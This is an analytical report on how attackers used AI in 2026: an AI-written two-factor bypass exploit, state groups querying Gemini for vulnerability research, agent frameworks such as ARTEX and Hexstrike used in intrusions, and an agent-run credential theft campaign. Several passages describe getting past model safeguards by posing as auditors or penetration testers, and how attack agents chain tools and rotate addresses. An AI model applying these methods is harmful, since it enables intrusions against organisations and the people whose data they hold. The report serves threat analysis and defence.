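Several "prominent" criminal hackers had teamed up to attack a large number of targets through software flaws. GTIG examined exploits linked to the plan and found a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which fixed it. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* quotes GTIG's Hultquist as saying the group behind the exploit had a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation".

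Google's full report and a short announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, state only that Google's discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) gives another reason the attack may have failed, which is that the criminals made errors in implementing the exploit that probably interfered with its use. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* goes further than Google by treating the attack as definitely prevented and crediting the discovery to Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding software flaws. Google wrote that Big Sleep had once helped find a flaw that hackers were about to use, but it did not connect that flaw to this case. It declined to tell CyberScoop how it had found the exploit.

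Google also withheld the names of the tool and the criminals. According to the New York Times article *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw* (Volz, 2026), Google did not say whom they meant to attack or exactly when. GTIG had detected the flaw "within the past few months", but SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild* notes that the exploit's own date is unclear. Google did not identify the AI model either, but believed it was neither Gemini nor Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws.

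There is a reasonable case for not naming the tool, since some of its users had probably not installed the fix. But without the name, outside researchers cannot examine the flaw or test whether the models available at the time could have found it.

### A mistake in the login logic

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. It exists mainly because passwords leak. The exploit bypassed the second step, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password. That requirement limits a mass attack only partly, because criminals collect and trade stolen passwords in bulk. A tool for administering computers is also an attractive target, since an intruder may gain control of whatever the tool manages.

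Google traced the flaw to a "hardcoded" trust assumption. The developer had written an exception to the two-factor check into the program, and the exception relied on something that should not have been trusted. Google did not explain what that was. As an invented example, a developer might let a program's own components skip the second check, assuming that no outsider could pass for one of them. If an outsider can, the outsider can skip the check too, even though the code works as the developer intended.

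Most automatic tools for finding flaws look for other kinds of mistake. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of strange input and watches for crashes. A static analysis tool searches the code, without running it, for known dangerous patterns, such as a stranger's input reaching a sensitive operation. The administration tool did not crash when someone skipped the second check, and the route past it was part of the program. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, GTIG's review of the previous year's zero-days, notes that makers struggle to detect such design flaws because the software is "behaving as designed" (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

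A language model can approach the code more as a human reviewer would. It can work out why the developer required a second factor and notice that an exception elsewhere defeats that purpose. Google thinks the leading models are increasingly good at this, although they still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large business software. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SC Media that models can now spot contradictions that people missed. But people find logic flaws too, and Charrier and colleagues report that attackers often exploited them in business equipment in 2025. The kind of flaw therefore makes it plausible that AI found this one, but does not show that it did.

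### The evidence that AI wrote the script

Google based its conclusion on the "structure and content" of the exploits. The Python script was full of explanatory notes like those in a tutorial. It had detailed help menus, neat code for colouring its text output, and the regular formatting of a textbook example. It also included a made-up severity score for the flaw on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

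The invented score is harder to explain without AI than the other clues. A person who publishes a demonstration exploit may well add instructions and a help menu, and many programmers copy the same tidy templates. But a secret flaw has no official score, and a criminal gains nothing by making one up for a private script. Language models are trained on many published descriptions of flaws that include a score, and they often fill in such details without any basis.

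Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, reviewed the findings before Google published them. He told Volz that it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote code, but he found these clues compelling and called them "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene". Hultquist told Volz that Google had further indicators of AI authorship but declined to discuss them. Outsiders therefore can't assess those indicators, which may be the strongest part of the case.

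Google seems to have made its wording slightly firmer after publication. On 11 May, Volz quoted the report as expressing high confidence that the criminals had "likely leveraged" an AI model. A later version leaves out "likely". The original could mean only that Google was sure AI use was probable, whereas the later version means that Google was nearly sure the criminals had used AI. Google does not explain the change, and its published evidence has not changed.

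A model probably wrote much of the script. A criminal could have faked the signs, but there is no obvious reason to make a private exploit look machine-made.

### Whether AI also found the flaw

Google's claim of high confidence covers both the "discovery and weaponization" of the flaw, meaning finding it and turning it into a working attack. The published clues mainly concern the second step. A skilled hacker could have found the flaw by reading the code, or bought it from someone else, and then asked a model to write the script. That script could have had the same notes, formatting and invented score.

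A commenter raised this problem on the discussion forum Hacker News, under *Google says criminal hackers used AI to find a major software flaw*. The commenter asked how an attack could show that a model had discovered the flaw, unless investigators had seized the hackers' computers and recovered their conversations with the model. Google has not reported doing so. The company that runs the model might be able to find the conversations in its records, but Google has not said which company that is, and the criminals may have run an open-weight model themselves.

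GTIG's statements to CyberScoop were more cautious than its report. GTIG was fairly confident that the group had used AI in a meaningful way throughout the process, but had "yet to determine" whether AI had discovered the flaw. This is hard to reconcile with the report's high confidence that AI supported the discovery, unless "support" means something modest, such as explaining parts of the code to a person looking for flaws. Some press accounts did not distinguish between AI supporting the discovery and making it. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), for example, reports that the model "appeared to identify" the trust assumption in the login code.

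It is a reasonable guess that AI found the flaw, but the evidence does not support high confidence. Models are good at finding flaws of this kind, and the criminals were clearly willing to use a model. Defenders had also shown that AI could find unknown flaws. Hultquist told CyberScoop that the "watershed moment" came when Big Sleep found one in late 2024. But all of this would be equally true if a person had found the logic flaw and a criminal had later given it to a chatbot.

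*The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a post by a security industry veteran on the blog Unmitigated Risk, accepts that AI discovered the flaw but considers the script the weak part, because the criminals left in the tutorial notes and the false score. That criticism is fair with regard to concealment, but the notes do not stop the program from working. The notes and the false score are also the best public evidence that AI was involved at all.

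Whether a person or the model found the flaw affects how far the case goes beyond the "productivity" gains that GTIG had found in January 2025. If a person found it, the model saved a competent hacker some programming time, much as Gemini had done for state groups. If the model found it, AI supplied the part of the work that is usually hardest to get. But the group already had a record of mass attacks, so AI may have made flaws easier to get rather than giving the group its first access to them. In either case, people chose to run the campaign and planned it together, and Google did not describe an AI agent taking part.

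### How many such exploits there might be

Hultquist told several news outlets that the problem was probably much larger. Axios quotes Hultquist as expecting "many more" such zero-days for each one that Google could link to AI. GTIG recognised this exploit because of what its developers had left in it, and a more careful criminal could have deleted the notes in minutes. GTIG is therefore unlikely to have caught the only example, but this reasoning doesn't show how many others there are.

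Code style will probably become a less reliable clue over time. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace told SC Media that AI-enabled malware was still "noisy" and easy to see, but she expected attackers to get better at masking it. As more programmers write ordinary software with AI, signs that a model wrote a piece of code will also be weaker evidence that the code is hostile. Unmitigated Risk notes that the hackers behind CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM had already used such code as camouflage. Investigators may then have to rely on evidence from attackers' servers or AI companies' records.

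In GTIG's yearly count, Charrier and colleagues found 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. GTIG could link only some of these to a type of attacker, and the table shows the numbers for criminals and Chinese state spies.

| Year | All exploited zero-days | Linked to criminals | Linked to Chinese state spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 10 | 12 |
| 2024 | 78 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 9 | at least 10 |

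The 2025 total was within the range of 60 to 100 that GTIG had seen in the previous four years, so there was no sign by then that AI had caused a surge. The count includes only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed. One more would hardly change it. The May flaw might not qualify anyway, because GTIG counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a fix was public. If the criminals never tried the script on a victim, the flaw does not meet that definition. Google wrote in its May summary that it had identified an attacker "using" the exploit, but added in the next sentence that it may have prevented its use.

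Criminals had also carried out large zero-day campaigns with no reported help from AI. In 2025, an attacker who claimed a connection to the CL0P extortion brand broke into systems running Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage their operations. The attacker exploited at least one flaw by 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a fix, and later emailed executives at numerous organisations, claiming to have stolen their data. That campaign did far more known harm than the AI-written exploit, which has no known victims.

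AI could still matter a good deal if it makes zero-day exploits easy to produce. Hultquist told Fortune (2026) that government spies usually work slowly and quietly, while criminals have to steal enough data for extortion, or launch ransomware, before defenders stop them. Criminals are therefore among those with the most to gain from speed. A group that could produce a new exploit every week would also lose less when a software maker fixed a flaw it was using.

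Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that AI was "measurably changing" how quickly people discovered and exploited software flaws. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, the study found that the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled in 2026, and that half of those AI discovered could let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer. Disclosures include flaws that researchers and software makers find and report, so the increase does not mean that attacks doubled. AI is not the only cause of the faster pace. Ryan Dewhurst of the security company watchTowr told The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, that the time between discovery and attack had been shrinking for years.

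### State hackers' research into flaws

Google had direct evidence that state groups used AI, because some of them asked Gemini for help. It saw particular interest in vulnerability research among groups linked to China and North Korea, but did not connect any of this work to a zero-day or a later attack.

UNC2814, a suspected Chinese group, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in analysing compiled programs. The group was studying the built-in software of TP-Link devices and programs that use the Odette File Transfer Protocol, which businesses use to exchange files. In one example, the user claimed to be auditing a router for flaws that would let someone run code on it without logging in. Such flaws are especially useful to attackers because, unlike the two-factor flaw, they require no stolen password.

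UNC2814 used the expert role to try to get its requests past Gemini's safeguards, which cannot easily distinguish such a user from a real auditor. Google did not say how Gemini responded or whether UNC2814 found anything.

APT45, a North Korean group also called Andariel, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly listed flaws one after another and check whether demonstration exploits for them worked. Google counted prompts, and a single exploit may take many, so Axios's phrase "thousands of exploits" may overstate how many the group tested. Google concluded that the group was building a collection of exploits that would be "impractical to manage" without AI.

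Unmitigated Risk explains why volume can make up for a model's mistakes. If a model often gets an exploit wrong, a group can ask for many attempts, test them all and keep the few that work. This suits exploits well because it is fairly clear whether the code gets into a practice system. The group needs cheap access and a reliable test more than it needs a highly capable model. Google noticed that hackers were also trying out AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which would provide such a test.

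APT45 worked on flaws that were already public, so this is not another case of AI finding zero-days. The work could still be dangerous because many organisations install fixes late. Charrier and colleagues linked five exploited zero-days to North Korean state groups in 2024 and none in 2025. If those groups had few zero-days, a large stock of dependable exploits for known flaws may have been useful to them.

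Other hackers, whom Google did not name, experimented with a public project called "wooyun-legacy". It is an add-on for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and draws on more than 85,000 real flaws that the Chinese platform WooYun collected from security researchers between 2010 and 2016. That figure is Google's; The Hacker News gives the number as over 5,000. The add-on gives Claude knowledge from past cases to use when it reviews new code, without retraining the model.

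The cases are at least ten years old, and much of the software in them has presumably changed or disappeared. But developers keep making similar mistakes, including the kind of misplaced trust found in the administration tool. Google thinks the add-on can steer a model towards logic flaws that it "might otherwise fail to prioritize". Google published no test of how many more flaws a model finds this way, and did not report that the hackers had found any with the add-on.

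### AI-built exploits after May

Researchers and a journalist soon showed more clearly what AI could do, because they disclosed their own use of it. In October, the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to help build an exploit for Google's Chrome browser in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). The exploit combined three flaws to run code on a Windows computer, and Google has fixed all three. This was much harder than skipping a login check, since an attacker has to get through several layers of protection in a browser.

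In November, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) described how Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on for the website software WordPress, used by more than 40,000 websites. By then, a criminal could have found some serious flaws with AI without rare skills or special access. This makes it easier to believe that criminals were doing so, but it is weak evidence about the May exploit, which its developers wrote at least six months earlier, probably with an older model.

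A flaw that AI finds for defenders can also help attackers. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes a major flaw that AI found in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Details leaked online while researchers were rushing to fix the flaw, so attackers did not need AI to find it, and attempts to exploit it surged. A published fix can also reveal a flaw. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that by November attackers had an AI tool for turning fixes into exploits.

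## State hackers' trials of ready-made attack agents

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses they find. Much of this work is repetitive, so developers have published free frameworks that let a language model do parts of it. State hackers began using these frameworks too. In GTIG's reports, one group was trying out a framework in February, another was scanning real companies with two of them by May, and at the end of October Google described break-ins.

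### How an attack framework works

An attack framework lets a language model work as an agent by connecting it to ordinary security programs, such as scanners. The framework runs whichever program the model picks and returns the output so that the model can choose its next step. Hexstrike connects the model to these programs through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software.

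Most frameworks also need a memory. Scanning a large company produces more text than a model can process at once, and a model retains nothing from one session to the next. The framework therefore stores the findings and gives the model the relevant ones at each step.

ARTEX, which became the best known of these frameworks in the autumn, uses several agents. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which draws on research by the security company Wiz, a user gives ARTEX a target and an objective. A planner agent then chooses each step, worker agents run the tools, and every result goes into a shared graph of the target's systems and their weaknesses.

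A state hacker can use a ready-made attack agent exactly as a hired security tester would, because the software cannot check whether the user has the target's permission.

### February: APT31 tries Hexstrike

The Chinese group APT31 posed to Gemini as a security researcher trying out Hexstrike and had the model analyse flaws and write testing plans. Google reported in February that the group also asked Gemini to go through test results for specific targets in the United States. The tests covered ways to run code on a target's computers, insert commands into a database through a website, and get past the filters that protect websites.

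The case was probably a trial that involved real targets. Google described it as "trialing" Hexstrike, but APT31 used the same word in its prompt as part of a cover story, and a group already working on a real target would have had as much reason to use it. If the test results were genuine, someone had already probed the American systems. Google did not say whether Hexstrike or a person ran the tests, and it reported no break-in.

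At least one criminal seller was using Hexstrike too. Tom's Hardware quotes Google's finding that the Xanthorox service was partly built on it.

### May: scans of two companies in East Asia

Three months later, Google described a suspected Chinese group that had used Hexstrike and Strix against a technology company in Japan and a well-known cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The group ran Hexstrike with Graphiti, a memory system that records how facts change over time, so the agent could keep track of what was open to attack. The agent switched by itself between a program that lists a company's web addresses and one that checks which of them respond.

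The group used Strix, a multi-agent framework, to look for flaws and confirm them. Scanners raise many false alarms, and without Strix a person would have had to check each one. Confirming a flaw often means trying to exploit it on the target, so using Strix may have come closer to an attack than using Hexstrike did.

This was a deployment, since the group used the tools on real companies, but Google did not report that the group got into either company. Google wrote that the language model had become "an active participant in the offensive chain", which is fair if the chain includes reconnaissance. It concluded more narrowly about this case that such frameworks could scale up "discovery activities" with little human oversight. It did not say how often a person had stepped in.

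### September: an agent that a group tried to build

Google reported in September that a China-linked espionage group had taken a different approach, trying to design and build its own agent for the early stages of a break-in. The group did not finish the agent, so it had none to test.

The group may have wanted a private tool because defenders can study free software and learn to recognise it. But it then had to connect the model to the tools, store the results, and stop the model from repeating steps or inventing findings, all work that the developers of Hexstrike and Strix had already done. Other state hackers had managed this. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group ran Claude through its own framework against about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a few of them.

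The failed project was also not typical of what attackers could do by then. The same Google report described criminals whose agents built and ran a credential theft campaign in under six hours. Cybersecurity Dive's article on the report says that a range of state-linked and criminal groups had added AI to their attack frameworks in recent months.

### Why scanning is easier than breaking in

An agent can make mistakes while scanning and still succeed. Almost any response from the target is useful, and if one scan fails, the agent can run another. Scanning requires no password or working exploit, and the results are text, which models handle well. Companies also receive so many scans from strangers that one more may not attract much attention.

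A break-in requires a series of steps that must all work. If there are ten steps and an agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it will complete all ten only about 11% of the time. If it can try each step twice, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, it will succeed about 66% of the time. Retrying therefore helps agents a lot, but each failed attempt inside a network also gives defenders another chance to detect the intrusion. Some mistakes, such as locking the account the agent is using, can end the attack.

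An agent did well at more than scanning in an authorised test on a live network. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports that ARTEMIS, a multi-agent framework unrelated to ARTEX, came second overall when it competed with ten professional testers on the Stanford University computer science department's network. The professionals started with student accounts, so the test is better evidence of skill at finding weaknesses from inside a network than of skill at getting in from outside.

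### ARTEX and the break-ins of autumn 2026

A Chinese developer published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). They could download the kind of tool that the espionage group in Google's September report had failed to build.

GTIG and Mandiant responded on 30 October with a separate post, *ARTEX and Friends* (Google, 2026). It reported that attackers had used agent frameworks in recent "highly-automated intrusions", and advised defenders on dealing with them. Such use went well beyond the scans and flaw checks in the May report. Reed (2026) reports in *Google Threat Intelligence Group Finds Multiple Cyber Attacks Using Pentesting AI* that GTIG and Mandiant had seen several attackers use such frameworks to speed up their work. Shaw (2026) lists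 PentAGI as another of the post's frameworks in *Google Threat Intelligence Group flags 4 agentic threat tools*. Google cited the post in the first sentence of its November report as an example of attackers moving from basic prompts to multi-agent frameworks.

Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and the FBI published more detail on individual campaigns. The most damaging one they described was by Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a hacking group aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group had used ARTEX since September to break into the cloud systems of organisations in government, defence, finance and other fields. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, but Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed.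 The group also compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI says this gave access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers.

CrowdStrike's main case was another Chinese group, which it calls Vapor Panda. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that the group started using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the next 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had broken into nine organisations and installed a backdoor there. That is less than 5% of the targets, though CrowdStrike may have missed some break-ins. A low success rate matters less to attackers when an agent can attack so many targets so quickly.

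Zorz's account also shows how much the agents depended on people. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file from 2022 with login keys that nobody seems to have changed since. The agent used them to read officials' email, where it found settings for connecting to the internal network. It also needed another key, which the operator said came from an email leak in 2024. The agent combined these pieces, but it had not obtained the login keys or the additional key itself.

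Agents also process a lot of text, so a cheap model is a big advantage. The planning agents in one Vapor Panda break-in took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. According to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the group used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one other commercial model. The FBI found that DeepSeek's models were also the most common on other attackers' ARTEX systems, because they were capable and fairly cheap, and did not visibly refuse requests presented as penetration testing.

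In another campaign, people did the first part of the attack by hand. Zorz also describes attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America that the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers, who probably spoke Chinese, got in through a database server, looked around for about a day and did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a program that took commands from CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework. Within two minutes, the agent had secured its access and examined the computer. It spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it needed less than an hour to move to other computers, collect passwords and copy a database. The attack went from installation to control of the network's main administrator accounts in three to four days.

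The agent in the Kaspersky case carried out the later stages of the attack, which neither of Google's two Hexstrike cases reached. But people had already gained the foothold it started from, and the organisations it attacked may have had weak defences.

### Who gains from the frameworks

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such frameworks reduce the skill an attacker needs. The FBI goes further, writing that people with "minimal technical expertise" can use ARTEX to run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is plausible because a novice can state a goal in ordinary language and let the model choose the tools.

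The best-documented users, though, were experienced hackers. In late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the framework, including China's Salt Typhoon and North Korea's Onyx Sleet, which Google calls APT45. Microsoft concluded that ARTEX had helped them "accelerate their existing workflows", such as reconnaissance and attacks on passwords. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, adds that American news outlets had linked ARTEX to alleged attacks on the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies.

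Criminals also used ARTEX. The FBI says that for-profit attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The harm was serious, but it doesn't show how skilled the attackers were. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports CrowdStrike's forecast that low-skilled hackers would become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. So far, there is stronger evidence that frameworks make capable groups faster than that they make beginners capable.

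The FBI found that ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, which may trigger alarms. But defenders have little time to respond before the attack is over.

### Withdrawing a free tool

ARTEX's developer said the tool was for authorised testing and withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then, according to IntelFusions, other GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies. Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days after the withdrawal. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that ThreatBook later withdrew CyberStrikeAI's code, but independent copies of that framework also remain available.

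In early November, the FBI cited a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. By December, researchers had found 8,427, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). These figures don't measure the number of attackers, because some of the panels presumably belong to legitimate testers, researchers or curious students. The researchers also counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved could appear twice. The counts also exclude every panel behind a firewall, where a careful spy would put one.

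## September 2026: a credential theft campaign run by agents in six hours

Some attackers were building their own multi-agent systems before ARTEX came out in July 2026. The main case in Google's report of 8 September happened between April and June. An attacker who was probably after money built a system from an AI coding chatbot and some written instructions. The attacker had already broken into one organisation's cloud, and used the system there to collect thousands of credentials (passwords, access tokens and keys) belonging to others. Planning the campaign, building the system and running it took less than six hours.

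### How the campaign worked

Markovic (2026) gives the fullest press account in *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. Mandiant investigated the case and suspected a financial motive. The attacker got into the organisation's cloud infrastructure, then set up a multi-agent framework there using the chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents.

Coding chatbots write software on request, and many can also run it, read the error messages and try again. A user who gives one a harmful goal and the right tools therefore has most of what an attack agent needs. The instructions in this case were files in Markdown, a simple text format that programmers often use to guide AI coding tools. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the files served as "operational playbooks" for the scanning and the theft.

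The agents scanned for weak systems and collected credentials. GTIG wrote that, "without manual intervention", the AI managed the scans, fixed problems during the run and kept changing the internet addresses that the scans came from.

Changing addresses helps attackers because many companies automatically block an address that sends too many suspicious requests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the traffic also looked legitimate because it came from the hacked organisation's own addresses. A company that received it could not easily block the whole cloud provider, since its customers and suppliers may use the same one.

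Press accounts do not explain how the agents got credentials from weak systems. Some servers leave password files open to anyone, while on others an attacker has to exploit a flaw to reach them. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes GTIG's Hultquist as calling the case a "mass exploitation campaign", which suggests that the agents exploited flaws at least some of the time.

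Ordinary scripts can do much of this work. GTIG acknowledged, in a passage Gizmodo quotes, that script-based automation "has long been a staple" of hackers' operations. A script can scan a long list of systems and switch addresses on a schedule, but it usually cannot recover from an error that its author did not foresee. The agents in this campaign could recover from such errors, which is the main reason to call them agents.

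### What the six hours include

The six hours don't include the first break-in. The attacker was already inside the organisation's cloud when work on the agents began, and it is unclear how the attacker got in or how long that took. It could have taken weeks, or a few minutes with a leaked key.

Some coverage gets this wrong. ITPro's opening sentence says the agents also compromised the cloud, although the article later gives the correct order. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) says the attackers let AI agents "run the break-in". It appeared on 17 November, the day after Google's next report, so a reader could also easily mistake this spring campaign for the main case in that report.

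The six hours may not include all of the preparation either. ITPro calls the playbooks "preconfigured" and CyberInsider calls the instructions "predefined", so the attacker probably had at least some of them ready at the start. Good instructions can take a long time to write and test, but the attacker may have reused them from earlier campaigns, copied them from someone else or had a chatbot draft them.

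The campaign also ended before the stage where most thieves make money, because someone still had to sell the credentials or use them to break into other systems. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) notes that Google did not say what happened to the credentials.

### What people did

The attacker decided to steal credentials in bulk, gave the chatbot its prompt and instructions, and placed the system in the hacked cloud. After that, the agents seem to have needed little help. eSecurity Planet describes the agents in the September report as working "under human direction", while IBTimes UK refers to "Almost No Human Intervention". Both can be true if the attacker set the direction at the start and then mostly left the agents alone.

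GTIG's phrase "without manual intervention" covers managing the scans, fixing problems and changing addresses. A person could still have watched the run, picked the range of targets or sorted the results. The number of people involved is also unclear. The Hacker News calls the attacker a group, while IBTimes UK illustrates the story with "a single human operator".

### How good the evidence is

The evidence of AI's role is better for this campaign than for the zero-day case from May, in which GTIG had to infer from a script's style that a model had written it. This time Mandiant was investigating the cloud in which the agents ran, and Google can describe the prompt and the instructions as well as the result, so the investigators probably recovered some of the attacker's own files or logs.

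Outsiders cannot check Google's account of the campaign. EconoTimes reports that Google did not name the attacker or the organisation whose cloud the attacker used, or give an exact number of stolen credentials. Google has not tied the campaign to UNC6780, a criminal group that also steals credentials and features heavily in the same report. The chatbot's identity is not public either. If it was a commercial service, it would be useful to know whether it refused any requests and whether its operator noticed anything before Mandiant did.

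Google has not said how many organisations lost credentials, which is the most important missing figure. A single badly protected server can hold hundreds of keys, so the "thousands" of credentials might have come from a few dozen organisations or from more than a thousand. Some were probably out of date, as stolen passwords often are. The campaign was large for six hours' work, but the harm can't be estimated from what Google has published.

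### Where the agents saved time

According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers saw no new hacking technique in the campaign, but considered it significant because of how quickly and independently the agents could organise existing ones. Google did not say how long the campaign would have taken without AI, so how much time AI saved is a matter of judgement.

The scanning was probably not much faster than usual, since its speed depends mostly on computers and network connections. More time was probably saved in building the system. A programmer would have to write or adapt programs that scan, store the results and switch addresses, and then get them to work together. That could easily take several days, and a coding chatbot can do a lot of it in an hour or two.

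The agents also reduced the usual delays between steps of an attack. If a script fails at two in the morning, nothing happens until its owner wakes up and looks at it. Morris points out in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that defenders partly depend on such pauses and that agents can shorten them. A campaign of under six hours could start at midnight and finish before most of the victims' staff got to work.

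Speed is especially useful to an attacker who works from someone else's cloud, because the owner may notice the activity at any time and shut it down. This attacker had to stay hidden for less than a working day. The owner also pays for the computing, which is one reason attackers steal access to clouds and AI services.

ITPro reports that the framework let the attacker operate at a scale and speed usually associated with larger, better-funded groups. That is plausible for scanning and collecting credentials, which are easy to repeat across many targets, but less certain for a whole attack. eSecurity Planet mentions a simulation in which AI agents took 10 hours to breach a company's network. That is still fast, but it was a simulation, and the attacker in Google's case had gained access before the six hours began.

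### The Recon server

GTIG also found a control server that an attacker had left open to the internet. It held a system called "Recon" for exploring targets and managing stolen credentials. Markovic lists some of the exposed files, including AGENTS.md, KNOWLEDGE.md and agentic_vuln_research.md, along with folders named "memory" and ".openclaw".

The names of these files and folders make it very likely that Recon used agents. AGENTS.md is a common name for a file of instructions to AI coding agents. OpenClaw is a free program for running AI agents, and it keeps its settings in a folder with that name. The agents presumably used the memory folder to keep notes from one session to the next. An operator who had only asked a chatbot for advice would have had little use for such files.

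Shortly after GTIG detected the server, a working dashboard replaced the open folder. The operator could use it to organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time and check which were valid. The secrets included API keys for cloud and AI services. A key that no longer works is worthless, and a thief with thousands of keys cannot test each one by hand.

The figure of 23,800 counts secrets, and one company may have lost hundreds of them. The agents may not have collected all of them, because the operator could have bought some or imported them from earlier thefts. According to Markovic, GTIG said that autonomous agents can research flaws, scan servers and carry out targeted exploits, but press accounts do not report how often Recon's agents did each of these things.

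GTIG regarded Recon as part of a change in how criminals steal credentials. Many have relied on infostealers, malware that copies the passwords saved on a person's computer. An infostealer works only after someone installs it by mistake, whereas agents can search servers for secrets without anyone at the victim opening a file. GTIG described this as a move from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting", where an endpoint is a device such as a laptop. Mitchell quotes GTIG calling it a "critical evolution". One server is limited evidence for such a strong claim, especially as criminals were already using ordinary scripts to scan servers for exposed keys.

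Recon and the six-hour campaign are easy to confuse because both involved agents, written instructions and bulk credential theft. Morris and CyberInsider both say GTIG found Recon separately, but the news site Techzine lists AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md among the playbooks in the six-hour campaign. Google has not claimed that the agents stole 23,800 secrets in six hours, though a reader who combined the two cases might conclude this.

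The same person could be behind both cases, but there is no confirmed link. The similar file names are weak evidence, since many programmers who use coding agents have a file called AGENTS.md. If the cases are unrelated, they are better evidence of what criminals in general are doing, because at least two operators would have been using agents to steal credentials by the summer of 2026.

### What Google had not seen

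CyberInsider reports that GTIG had not observed attackers using a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days against real targets. Such a system would have to discover an unknown flaw, write an exploit for it, choose a victim and carry out the attack without human help. In separate cases, criminals had probably used AI to write the exploit described in the May report, and agents had scanned for weak systems in the six-hour campaign.

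Other outlets report the statement more broadly, without mentioning zero-days. SiliconANGLE says GTIG had seen no "fully autonomous attack pipelines" used on targets, and eSecurity Planet says GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack from start to finish. The narrower version is probably closer to what GTIG meant, because Morris also limits it to zero-days and an outlet summarising a long report is more likely to drop such a detail than to add it.

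Most attackers don't need a zero-day, because they can use a stolen password or a flaw the victim has not fixed. On the narrower reading, GTIG's statement would still be true if an agent had carried out a whole attack in one of these ways. The six-hour campaign is consistent with both readings, because the attacker had broken into the cloud before the agents began.

Two Chinese espionage groups were working towards more complete systems. One never finished the agent it was trying to design with Gemini. The other experimented with AI coding tools to build an automated system for exploiting flaws and for the work that follows a break-in. Markovic reports that this second group used CC Switch, a program for switching between AI tools, to send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. Mitchell adds that the group had the models write exploit scripts and phishing messages and fix errors. This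 shows that the group wanted an automated attack system, but there is much less evidence about whether it could make one work.

According to Mitchell, GTIG had also seen no major leap in influence operations, and nobody successfully using interactive AI bots in a live campaign.

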